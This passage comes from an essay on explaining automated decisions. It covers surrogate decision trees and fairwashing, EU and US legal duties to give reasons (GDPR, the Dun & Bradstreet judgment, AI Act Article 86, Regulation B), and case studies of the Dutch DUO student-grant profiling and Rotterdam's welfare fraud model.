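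Advice from the extracted tree can also fail. Suppose an applicant has an income score of 0.51 and a savings score of 0.40. For incomes between 0.5 and 0.6, the tree requires a savings score of at least 0.45. The applicant saves enough to reach 0.45, but the model still refuses the application because the two scores total only 0.96. Telling the applicant that the scores must add up to 1 would have been shorter, true and more useful.

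### Rules that name the wrong reason

A surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different facts. In Rudin's main example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too, even after taking age and criminal history into account. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

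A linear surrogate could include ethnicity in its explanation of a model that never used it. Suppose a model gives 20-year-olds a risk score of 1, and 40- and 60-year-olds a score of 0. The best-fitting straight line gives about 0.83, 0.33 and −0.17, so it is too high for 40-year-olds. If one ethnic group has unusually many 40-year-olds, a linear surrogate that can also use ethnicity will fit better by lowering that group's scores.

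Rudin's criticism shows that the linear model could not establish whether COMPAS used race, but not that COMPAS ignored it. The criticism also doesn't affect ProPublica's separate comparison of how often COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants, which needed no surrogate. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. These names would help readers avoid mistaking a pattern ("the scores tend to be higher for this group") for a cause ("your score is high because you belong to this group").

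The opposite mistake is more useful to a dishonest lender. In the earlier file of 100 borrowers, one tree refused everyone with arrears and another refused everyone in the high-default postcodes, and the two disagreed about only ten people. A lender that decides by postcode could publish the arrears tree as its explanation and truthfully report a fidelity of 90%. Of the 48 people the lender refuses, 44 would receive a letter citing arrears that they really have. They could confirm the arrears and would have no reason to suspect that they were refused because of their postcode.

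Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues named this kind of deception "fairwashing" in 2019 and showed that it could be automated. Their program searches many rule lists that imitate a black box and selects those that look fairer than the black box is.

Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani then tested whether misleading explanations could lead people to trust a model. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and wrote explanations that closely matched its outputs but mentioned only more acceptable facts. Participants who knew the field were more willing to trust the model when they saw these explanations than when they saw that it used race and gender. Their expertise protected them little because they could use it to judge whether the stated reasons were acceptable, but not whether they were the model's real reasons.

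Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish explanations that come from the decision process itself from "post-hoc rationalisation", which only fits the observed outputs. They warn that users may be unable to tell the two apart. A branch from a surrogate tree looks the same on paper as a branch from the tree that made the decision. An auditor who can run the lender's model can test directly whether changing only an applicant's postcode changes the outcome, but the applicant usually has no such access.

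### Exact reasons, limited guarantees and audits

Defenders of extraction can point out that a lender can give a true reason without a surrogate, because programs can now find minimal sufficient reasons directly from random forests and boosted trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes how. The procedure is similar to the earlier test of branch 3, but a logic solver has to check each fact against the whole ensemble.

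For a model like HART, this would take 34 checks per suspect, one for each fact, and each check could be slow because the model has so many large trees. The resulting explanation would account for the forecast exactly, but it might be too long to read easily. A reason that listed 25 of the 34 facts would tell a suspect little, and nobody could confirm it without the model and a solver.

Another approach is to make the ensemble smaller without changing its outputs. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) presents a method that removes trees from a boosted ensemble and adjusts the weights of the rest to keep every output the same. In *PACE*, Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues (2026) first add new trees that can replace several old ones. Their program looks for a case on which the old and new ensembles disagree, corrects the weights, and repeats this until it can prove that no such case is left. A smaller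 ensemble is easier to audit, but its trees still vote, so no single branch explains a decision.

PACE can also limit its guarantee to realistic cases in which the original ensemble had a clear lead. Akkerman and colleagues argue that equally accurate models often disagree about cases without one, so copying the original there would only preserve an arbitrary choice. This limit makes sense for compressing a model but is awkward for explaining its decisions. If the guarantee required a lead of ten votes, it would not cover the person whom HART rated high risk by 248 votes to 242, and someone with so close a result has more reason than most to ask for an explanation.

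A hybrid model avoids the problem for some cases. It applies a readable set of rules to the cases they cover and a black box to the rest. If the rules cover 70% of applicants, the lender can show those applicants the rule it used and tell the other 30% that no such rule exists for their decisions. It would have to justify giving the second group a less open decision, but it would not be inventing reasons for them.

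Surrogates are easier to defend as a tool for auditors. If a surrogate of a lender's model splits on postcode, an auditor can test that lead by changing postcodes in the model itself. If the lead is false, the auditor loses some time, but an applicant given a false reason in a refusal letter may try to correct the wrong thing. However, the absence of postcode from a surrogate doesn't prove that the model ignores it, as the arrears tree shows. Sheh and Monteath also judge explanations by how they will be used. They accept a plausible rationalisation from a service robot that took an unexpected route, but want the true reasons when someone is checking compliance or investigating a failure.

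Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. Born-again trees complicate this, since a perfect copy can be too large to read. But her point matters in practice when the copy is small. On the FICO data, the forest and its pruned tree of about 16 leaves were both right 69.7% of the time. A lender in that position has little reason to decide with the forest and show applicants the tree. If it decided with the tree, each applicant's branch would be the rule used to decide their application.

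## What the law requires of an explanation

A lender that uses a small decision tree can send each refused applicant the branch that decided their case, but even an exact copy of the branch may not satisfy European or American law. EU data protection law requires an explanation that the applicant can understand and use to contest the decision, and American credit law requires the principal reasons for the decision.

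### The right to an explanation in the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

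Article 15(1)(h) lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the person's own case or only a general description of the system. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment's logic, but the agency objected that the logic was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled for CK. It noted that the agency had said it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which was too little for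 her to understand her score.

The agency told CK nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. She went back to court, where the judges found clear signs that the information she had was wrong. It showed her credit standing as very good, although the real assessment had led to the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed her own data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to release a list of scores it had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers.

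The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result in their case. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data were used in the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse its owner from explaining it. The Court added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

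### What a branch leaves out

The Court objected to detailed descriptions because people cannot easily take them in. A branch of a decision tree describes every step that led to an outcome, but it can be short enough to take in easily. Applicant F's branch has only two conditions, "low income" and "under two years in the job". The objection would apply with more force to a branch with 19 conditions, or to a lender that sent an applicant all the branches of a large tree.

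Even a short branch can mislead. If the lender copies out applicant D's branch (adequate income, arrears, short time in the job), D learns which data the lender used but not that the income made no difference. The Court tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest the decision, so an accurate letter that leads D to argue about the income is arguably still inadequate.

Cutting the letter down to the arrears and the short job creates a different problem, because D would no longer learn that the lender had used the income at all. D needs to know both which facts the tree tested and which of them mattered. For the loan tree, a letter can do this in a few lines:

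> We considered your income, any arrears on earlier debts, and your time in your job. We lend to people who have at least two of the following: an adequate income, no arrears, and two years or more in the same job. You have one. With no arrears, or with two years in your job, you would have got the loan.

The last sentence gives D's two contrastive explanations, which is the kind of information the Court suggested.

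This letter also reveals the lender's whole rule. If the lender considers the rule a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much D may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that CK's expert wanted. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

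The letter gives no reason for the two-year cut-off, and the GDPR may not require one. The Court cited official guidelines under which an organisation should explain the rationale behind a decision or the criteria it used. On that wording, a lender that states its criteria clearly has probably done enough, even if it doesn't explain why a short time in a job counts against an applicant.

### Surrogates and the procedure "actually applied"

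Suppose the lender makes its decisions with a forest and explains them with a surrogate tree. If the forest refuses an applicant whom the tree would approve, the applicant is in much the same position as CK, because the explanation describes a different procedure from the one that produced the refusal. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the result of the real assessment.

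When the surrogate and the forest agree, the lender can argue more convincingly that the surrogate's branch is a permitted simplification, since the Court does not require the lender to disclose the full algorithm. But the branch describes a procedure that the lender did not apply, rather than leaving out details of the one it did. The judgment does not discuss surrogates, so this objection is an inference from its wording. The objection is strongest when the surrogate relies on different facts from the forest, as when a lender decides by postcode but sends out letters citing arrears.

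The lender could comply and still use the forest. It could run the forest again on D's record with the arrears removed, then with a longer time in the job, and report the results. Those results would be true of the model that made the decision, regardless of how faithful any surrogate was. The judgment therefore supports readable models less than one might expect, because it requires a true and intelligible account but lets the lender choose the model.

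That freedom is worth less for applicants like H, for whom no single change is enough. The lender would have to test changes in pairs. With 34 yes/no facts there are

$$\frac{34 \times 33}{2} = 561$$

pairs. A computer can try them all quickly, but somebody still has to choose which of the successful ones to put in the letter. With the loan tree, the lender can state the whole rule instead.

The Vienna court worried that an organisation could give false information if nobody could check it. The Court of Justice relied largely on authorities and courts to do the checking, because they can require the lender to show them what it withholds from the applicant. CK was refused before the ruling of October 2019 and was still waiting for her explanation in February 2025.

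### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer looks at the tree's output and then decides, the lender can argue that the article does not apply. The Court of Justice limited this argument in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

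The AI Act goes further. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can request an explanation of a decision that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The systems are those listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and they include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that authorities use to decide on essential benefits.

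The organisation must explain what part the AI system played in the decision and what the decision was mainly based on. A branch shows how the tree reached "refuse", but not whether the loan officer always follows the tree or looked at anything else in D's file.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. BEUC also argues that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should guide how Article 86 is interpreted, because the GDPR provision and Article 86 both use the word "meaningful" and both rights exist to help people use other rights. It wants organisations to provide explanations without waiting for a request, and in enough detail to reveal breaches of the Act,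 such as a lack of effective human oversight.

These are a campaigning organisation's proposals, and a court might read the article more narrowly. "The main elements of the decision" could cover less than the procedure and principles actually applied. For D, they could include the arrears and the short time in the job, but not the income.

The two laws also treat hand-written trees differently. If a flowchart written entirely by officials is not an "AI system", Article 86 does not cover it. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply whether a person wrote the tree or a program learned it.

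### When Article 86 takes effect

The EU amended the AI Act shortly before the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the main obligations for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) until 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the European Parliament adopted the law on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June.

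Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* contains no exception for it. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled.

For now, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has almost nothing to apply to. Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and so applies only from December 2027. In a presentation to member states, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the European Commission said that Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect, because no system would yet count as high-risk. The Commission was describing its own proposal, but the final law postpones the same sections, so the reasoning still holds. The Annex III list takes effect through Article 6, which weakens any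 argument by a refused applicant that a system's place on the list is enough.

Some high-risk systems may stay outside the Act even after December 2027, because it applies to systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly. A lender that introduces its loan tree in 2027 and doesn't change it might never have to give an explanation under Article 86. If the lender retrains the tree every year, it may have to argue about whether new questions and thresholds are a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

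### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also have stated that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even when a human could have made it. The proposal matters for explanations because Article 15(1)(h) refers to the decisions that Article 22 covers.

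The member states appear to have rejected the idea early on. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's first compromise text seemed to drop the changes to Article 22. But according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), the proposal was still before the Council and the Parliament in mid-July. The existing Article 22 applies until they adopt a change.

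### Principal reasons in American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give its reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a decision tree or a neural network made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement of reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal ones. The lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or to reach a qualifying score.

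The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

This last rule works badly with a branch. If the lender lists every condition on D's branch in this short form, the notice reads "income, arrears, length of employment". D would naturally conclude that the income was too low, when it was adequate.

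The lender therefore has to select from the branch, and the tree doesn't determine how. The table compares five possible rules for selecting. F, who has a low income, no arrears and a short time in the job, shares a branch with H.

| Rule for choosing the reasons | D | F | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every condition on the branch | Adequate income, arrears, short job | Low income, short job | Low income, short job |
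| First condition on the branch | Adequate income | Low income | Low income |
| A minimal sufficient reason | Arrears, short job | Low income, short job | Any two of low income, arrears and short job |
| Each fact that would reverse the refusal by itself | Arrears; short job | Low income; short job | None |
| Every unfavourable fact | Arrears, short job | Low income, short job | Low income, arrears, short job |

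The last three rules give the same sensible answers for D and F, but they differ for H. One leaves a choice between three pairs, one gives no reason, and one lists everything, including the arrears, which the tree never tested in H's case. A lender that names the arrears may be citing a factor it did not consider.

For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and report the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below it. The first uses the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the second uses the average among all applicants.

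The lender can try these methods on H by turning its tree into an equivalent score that gives one point for each favourable fact and requires two for a loan. H has no points. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants have exactly two points, and the lender uses them as the group at the pass mark.

| Factor | Average at the pass mark | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate income | 0.9 | 0.6 |
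| No arrears | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Two years or more in job | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Income is the main reason for H's refusal under the first method, but the arrears are the main reason under the second. With only three factors, the lender can list them all, but an applicant with ten unfavourable facts would get a different notice depending on the method. The score and the tree refuse exactly the same people, but the score counts H's arrears, while the tree refuses H without checking them. Most learned trees cannot be rewritten as such a simple score, so a lender that uses one of these trees needs another way to decide which reasons are principal.

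In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, issued a circular on complex algorithms. It stated that a lender may not use a model so complicated that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. It added that methods for explaining a model afterwards only approximate it, and that the lender must be able to check the approximation. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents.

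The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation but left the Act and Regulation B in place. A lender that decides by postcode still can't lawfully give arrears as its reason. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed changes to Regulation B, mainly on discrimination and special-purpose credit programmes, but not to the rule on principal reasons.

### Spain's BOSCO software

The GDPR and ECOA create duties to the person affected. A Spanish case instead concerned the public's right to inspect software that a government uses. The software, BOSCO, checks who is entitled to a discount on electricity bills. It uses criteria that officials wrote to decide whether applicants meet the legal definition of a "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable" consumer. *Comentario de la Sentencia del Tribunal Supremo 1119/2025* describes how Civio, a Spanish foundation, sought the source code from the ministry responsible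 for the discount scheme.

In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ruled for Civio in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*. The court weighed the limits on access in Spain's transparency law and concluded that the ministry had to provide the code. A published summary of the judgment describes access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against public authorities.

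The code matters even though the criteria were already public, because it determines what the software does and may not match those criteria. Errors in how BOSCO was set up affected thousands of vulnerable people.

For example, applicant E in the loan tree has a low income, no arrears and a long time in the job, and should get the loan under branch 5. But suppose a programmer has told the software to treat a missing employment date as zero months. If E's date is missing, the software follows branch 4 and refuses the loan. The published rules are correct and don't mention missing dates, so nobody could find the mistake by reading them. E might correct their own record, but someone with the code could find the fault that affects every applicant with a missing date.

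Source code would be a poor explanation for a person in CK's position, for the same reason that a complex formula would be. It is useful to an organisation like Civio, which has the time and skill to compare the program with the law. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* calls the ruling a key precedent for access to the automated systems that public administrations use. But the ruling is based on a law about public information, so it gives nobody a right to see the code behind a private lender's decision tree.

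## When a true account of the rule does not justify the decision

Suppose a lender avoids all the earlier problems. Its tree is small, its letters contain no redundant conditions, it chose the tree openly from several equally accurate ones, and it decides every application with that tree. Applicant F, who has a low income, no arrears and under two years in the job, then has a true account of the refusal. F can still ask why a low income and a short time in the job are good reasons to refuse a loan. That they are good reasons is the last of the five premises, and F cannot check it by reading the tree.

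### What a branch leaves out

A tree predicts whatever outcome it is built to predict. One lender might count a borrower as a defaulter after a single payment that is 90 days late, while another counts only people who never repay. Under the first definition, a borrower who fell 90 days behind during an illness is a defaulter, even if they later repaid everything with interest. F's branch ends in "refuse" and doesn't show which definition the lender used.

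Accurate predictions can still do harm if they predict the wrong outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The program predicted well how much a patient would cost, and this was used as a proxy for how ill they were. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

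Past decisions also affect the outcomes recorded in the training data. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If its loan officers used to refuse most applicants who were new to their jobs, the few they accepted probably had something else in their favour, so their repayments are weak evidence of whether the rest would have repaid. COMPAS has a similar problem because it predicts new arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who breaks the law.

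A decision tree can use only facts that were recorded. If F has paid the rent on time for ten years but the lender keeps no record of rent, F looks the same on file as an applicant who always pays it late.

### Rules that people understand but cannot make sense of

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish two complaints about machine learning. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too complex for a person to follow. It is non-intuitive if a person can follow its rules but cannot see why those rules should matter. The 509-tree forest that Durham police used is inscrutable. A small tree that refuses everyone who fills in the application form in capital letters would be easy to follow but non-intuitive.

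A readable tree shows people what the rule is, and often reveals that the reason for it is unclear. Selbst and Barocas argue that describing the rule more clearly won't fix this, because people need to know why the rule is what it is. They want developers to document their choices while building the model. For example, a lender's records might show that applicants who write in capitals default twice as often as others, and that nobody knows why. People could then argue about whether that is a good enough reason to refuse a loan.

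An intuitive rule can be just as hard to justify, because people may accept it without asking for evidence. The Dutch government used such a rule for 11 years.

### The Dutch student grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and some claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, the agency that pays the grants, DUO, gave every recipient a risk score. Caseworkers used the scores to help decide whose home to visit. More than 350,000 students received a score, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025).

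The score depended on the student's type of education, their age, and the distance between their address and their parents'. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report that DUO commissioned from a Dutch non-profit organisation, gives the formula:

$$\text{score} = R_1 \times (R_2 + R_3).$$

$R_1$ is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the other vocational levels, 1 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. $R_2$ comes from a table of ages and distances that gives more points to younger students and to those registered near their parents. $R_3$ can add points depending on the student's age when they left home and when they moved to their current address. Scores ran from 0 to 180, and DUO treated 60 or more as high risk.

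Suppose two students are the same age, live equally far from their parents and have 55 points before the education factor. The one at the lowest vocational levels scores 66, which is high risk, while the one at university scores 44, which is average.

This is a points score rather than a tree, although the officials who designed it in 2010 used what they called a "decision tree" to estimate misuse in separate groups of students. Without $R_3$, the four types of education, five age groups and eight known distance bands give only 160 combinations, so a tree with three questions on each branch could reproduce the score. The reasoning behind it was also easy to understand. DUO thought that younger students and vocational students lived away from home less often, and that students registered close to their parents were more likely to be living with them.

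The Dutch government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background. In November it announced that it would reverse all the decisions based on the profile, and it set aside €61 million for compensation.

### How a rule can carry a trait it never mentions

DUO's formula did not use ethnicity or nationality, and DUO held no data on students' migration background. In 2024 the Dutch statistics office supplied this data for groups of students. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used it to track how the 248,650 people who received the larger grant in 2014 fared in the checks. A student counts as having a non-European migration background if they or a parent were born outside Europe.

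| Group of students in 2014 | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|
| Everyone who received the larger grant | 22.0% |
| Students with a high-risk score | 36.0% |
| Students whom caseworkers selected for a check | 63.2% |
| Checked students with no misuse found | 45.5% |
| Checked students with misuse found | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European migration background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score, because education level and distance from their parents' home acted as proxies for background. At the lowest vocational levels, 63.3% of students had a non-European migration background, compared with 13.2% at university. The share was about 42% among students registered within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% among those more than 50 kilometres away. Students with this background also tended to be older, and the formula gave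 older students fewer points, but this effect was too weak to cancel the other two.

A single summary figure can hide a disparity between groups. In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score. Many of those born outside Europe had parents whose address DUO did not know, and the formula put these students in a separate "unknown" category. Children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented among the high-risk students.

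The loan tree could carry a protected trait in the same way. Suppose 40% of applicants have a low income and 20% have arrears, both among recent migrants and among everyone else. The only difference is that 70% of recent migrants have been in their job for under two years, compared with 30% of the others. The tree refuses anyone with at least two of these three adverse facts. If the facts are independent within each group and a share $c$ of the group has a short time in the job, the tree refuses a share

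$$0.08 + 0.44c.$$

That is 38.8% of recent migrants and 21.2% of everyone else. The tree never asks where anybody was born.

Unequal refusals don't prove that the job question is bad, because a feature can be both a proxy and a real predictor. European law therefore allows a neutral rule with unequal effects if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Holstege and colleagues cite a case in which the Court of Justice found indirect discrimination in a pension rule that disadvantaged part-time workers in Spain, more than 80% of whom were women. To defend the job question, a lender would have to show that it predicts default and that no other question would predict it as well while doing less harm.

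### Whether DUO's criteria predicted misuse

DUO's best defence was that its checks worked. It found misuse in just under 4% of cases in random samples from 2014 and 2017, compared with more than a third among students selected through the usual process. The education ministry concluded that checks based on the profile were about ten times as effective as random ones.

That comparison tests the whole process, including the caseworkers' choices, and doesn't show that each criterion was useful. To check the individual criteria, Algorithm Audit went back to the random samples. It found a significant link between distance and misuse for some distance bands, including the shortest above zero, but no adequate evidence for the age groups. Differences between types of education were significant in 2014 but not in 2017, which Algorithm Audit considered too inconsistent to base a profile on. Yet the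 formula gave students at the lowest vocational levels one and a half times the score of otherwise identical university students.

The samples contained only 387 and 293 students, so they included about 14 and 11 cases of misuse. Samples this small could easily have missed a real link with education, and Algorithm Audit accepts that a larger one might reveal it. But DUO was treating students differently, so it needed evidence of a link before it used the criterion.

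Its original evidence was even weaker. Officials chose the criteria from experience, common sense and patterns they noticed in lists of students. They set the weights using data on 934 students, but didn't document how they selected those students. If they selected students they already suspected, the weights partly reflected those suspicions.

### What a finding of misuse records

A modern agency might train a decision tree on past checks. Training would require a label for each student, and DUO's findings would have been a poor source of labels.

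Uneven checking is one reason a true account of a rule may not justify a decision. Suppose 4% of students in each of two groups misuse the grant, and an agency visits 620 students chosen at random from one group and 100 from the other. It will find about 25 cases in the first group and four in the second. A list of known cases would make misuse look far more common in the first group, although the rate is the same in both. Algorithm Audit calls this a magnifying-glass effect and considers it the main reason DUO found so much misuse among students with a non-European background.

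In this example, counting cases per visit removes the distortion, since the rate is 4% in both groups. But the 2014 figures imply that DUO found misuse in about 60% of its visits to students with a non-European background and 16% of its visits to everyone else, so the larger number of visits cannot explain the whole gap in its records. These rates are comparable only if caseworkers selected and judged students in the same way in both groups. Caseworkers did not select students at random, and Algorithm Audit could not examine whether the visits themselves were biased. It concludes that the data are not enough to tell whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often.

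The standard of proof was also low. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) explains that, after a change in the law, DUO only had to show it was plausible that a student did not live at the registered address. Inspectors called on Mohammed Elazizi four times during the day. He was often out because he had a full-time internship and a job as a taxi driver alongside his studies. Three neighbours told the inspectors that they had never seen "a student" there. DUO took back €1,269.60 and fined him €634.80.

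Elazizi challenged both decisions. The court upheld the first because DUO's account was plausible, but cancelled the fine because a punishment requires stronger proof. A training file would have to label him either "misuse" or "no misuse", although the court reached both results on the same evidence.

After June 2023, DUO selected students at random, let them submit more information after a visit, and found misuse in only 0.54% of cases. The ministry took the low figure to mean that random checks are ineffective. But the rate in earlier random samples was nearly 4%, so the old procedure may have wrongly classed some honest students as cheats. The student population had also changed, so the figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

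### Judging a person by the records of others

Elazizi told Amnesty International that selecting students by their type of education was prejudice: "You judge a person without knowing them." That objection would apply even if the criteria had predicted misuse well.

In a well-known example from 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with a thousand spectators, only 499 of whom paid. If the organisers sue one spectator at random, the chance that this person did not pay is 50.1%. Civil courts usually decide by what is more likely than not, yet most people think it would be wrong to make the spectator pay on this evidence. F's position is similar. If 12 of the 20 past borrowers on F's branch defaulted, the lender has evidence about those 20 people but has not seen F do anything wrong.

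In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Frederick Schauer replies that nobody can avoid generalising. A loan officer who meets F and decides that F seems reliable is also relying on experience of other people. More questions would put F in a smaller group, but the lender would still be judging F by that group. A lender also has a defence that the rodeo organisers lack, because nobody can yet have direct evidence of whether F will repay.

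Benjamin Eidelson takes a position between the two. He argues that treating people as individuals is compatible with using statistics but requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have chosen to live. By this standard, the lender wrongs F if it could easily have asked about F's ten years of punctual rent payments and did not. The standard would also support DUO's later practice of letting students add evidence after a visit.

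A group's overall default rate can also be wrong for smaller groups within it. Suppose a file contains 1,000 borrowers who have been in their jobs for a short time. Of these, 800 have lived in the country for years, and 30% of them default. The other 200 have new jobs because they recently arrived in the country, and 10% of them default. The overall rate is 26%. A lender that refuses anyone in a group where more than one in six defaults would refuse all 1,000, although the recent arrivals' default rate is well below its limit. Asking where applicants were born would correct the error but would use the trait that the law protects. Asking why the job is recent might correct much of the error without using that trait.

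How much evidence a decision-maker needs also depends on how it uses the prediction. Using a profile to decide whom to visit is easier to justify than using it to take away a grant. The ministry stresses that DUO's score only helped select students for visits, and that caseworkers decided whether a student had misused the grant. Amnesty International replies that because so little proof was required, being selected put students at risk of a wrongful finding.

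### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Rotterdam had a similar aim but used a far more complicated model. From 2017 to 2021, the city scored people on welfare to help decide whom to investigate. The model was an ensemble of 500 boosted trees that used 315 facts about each person, including age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions. It was trained on more than 12,000 past investigations. The labels in that data did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes, so people who struggled with the paperwork could look like cheats.

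The news organisations Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data, and published their analysis in 2023. They changed one characteristic at a time and compared the scores. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch each tended to raise a person's score.

No claimant could have followed 500 trees, so this model also fails the earlier premises. But making it readable would not have been enough to justify its use. If Rotterdam had replaced it with a tree that used the questions "does this person speak Dutch well?" and "is this person a woman?", claimants could have followed every branch and would still have had the same objection. The first question works as a proxy for migrant origin, and the second is directly about a protected trait.

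### What people are owed besides an explanation

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what follows from cases like these. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, her term for the ability to represent one's own interests to an institution and pursue them within it. People have a strong interest in this ability when an institution has power over them and they cannot easily leave, and they can exercise it only if they know the institution's rules. Vredenburgh concludes that they have a right to have explained to them how the rules produced a decision and what is supposed to justify those rules. F's branch explains how the rules produced the decision but not what is supposed to justify them.

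Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability deserves so much attention. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that people want it mainly as a means to other ends, such as justifying a model's outputs or preventing discrimination, and that there are other ways to achieve them. A doctor can be justified in trusting a reliable test without knowing how it works. An auditor can look for discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups, as the investigators did with DUO.

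The DUO case also shows a limit to justifying a model by its reliability. DUO's checks looked effective because it measured success by its own findings of misuse. A model that predicted those findings perfectly would have reproduced every mistake in them. Testing reliability therefore requires checking independently whether a student lived at the address and examining how the caseworkers reached their findings.

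Gianclaudio Malgieri argues in *"Just" Algorithms* (2021) that data protection law should be read as requiring a justification as well as an explanation. The organisation would have to show that its automated decisions are, among other things, fair, necessary and proportionate. In *Beyond explainability* (2022), Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer distinguish an explanation, which describes the system itself, from a justification, which appeals to a standard outside it, such as a law or an ethical principle. A branch of a decision tree therefore can't contain its own justification.

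A separate duty to justify decisions does not settle who judges the justification. DUO could have written a plausible one in 2012, citing common sense and the need to prevent fraud. The duty would have protected students only if someone independent had asked for the evidence behind the education factor.

The form of an explanation can also favour one side of the argument. Barocas and colleagues observe that the principal reasons in American credit notices work more like a justification, because they show what counted against the applicant, whereas counterfactuals work more like advice. But a list of principal reasons doesn't show whether the lender was right to rely on them.

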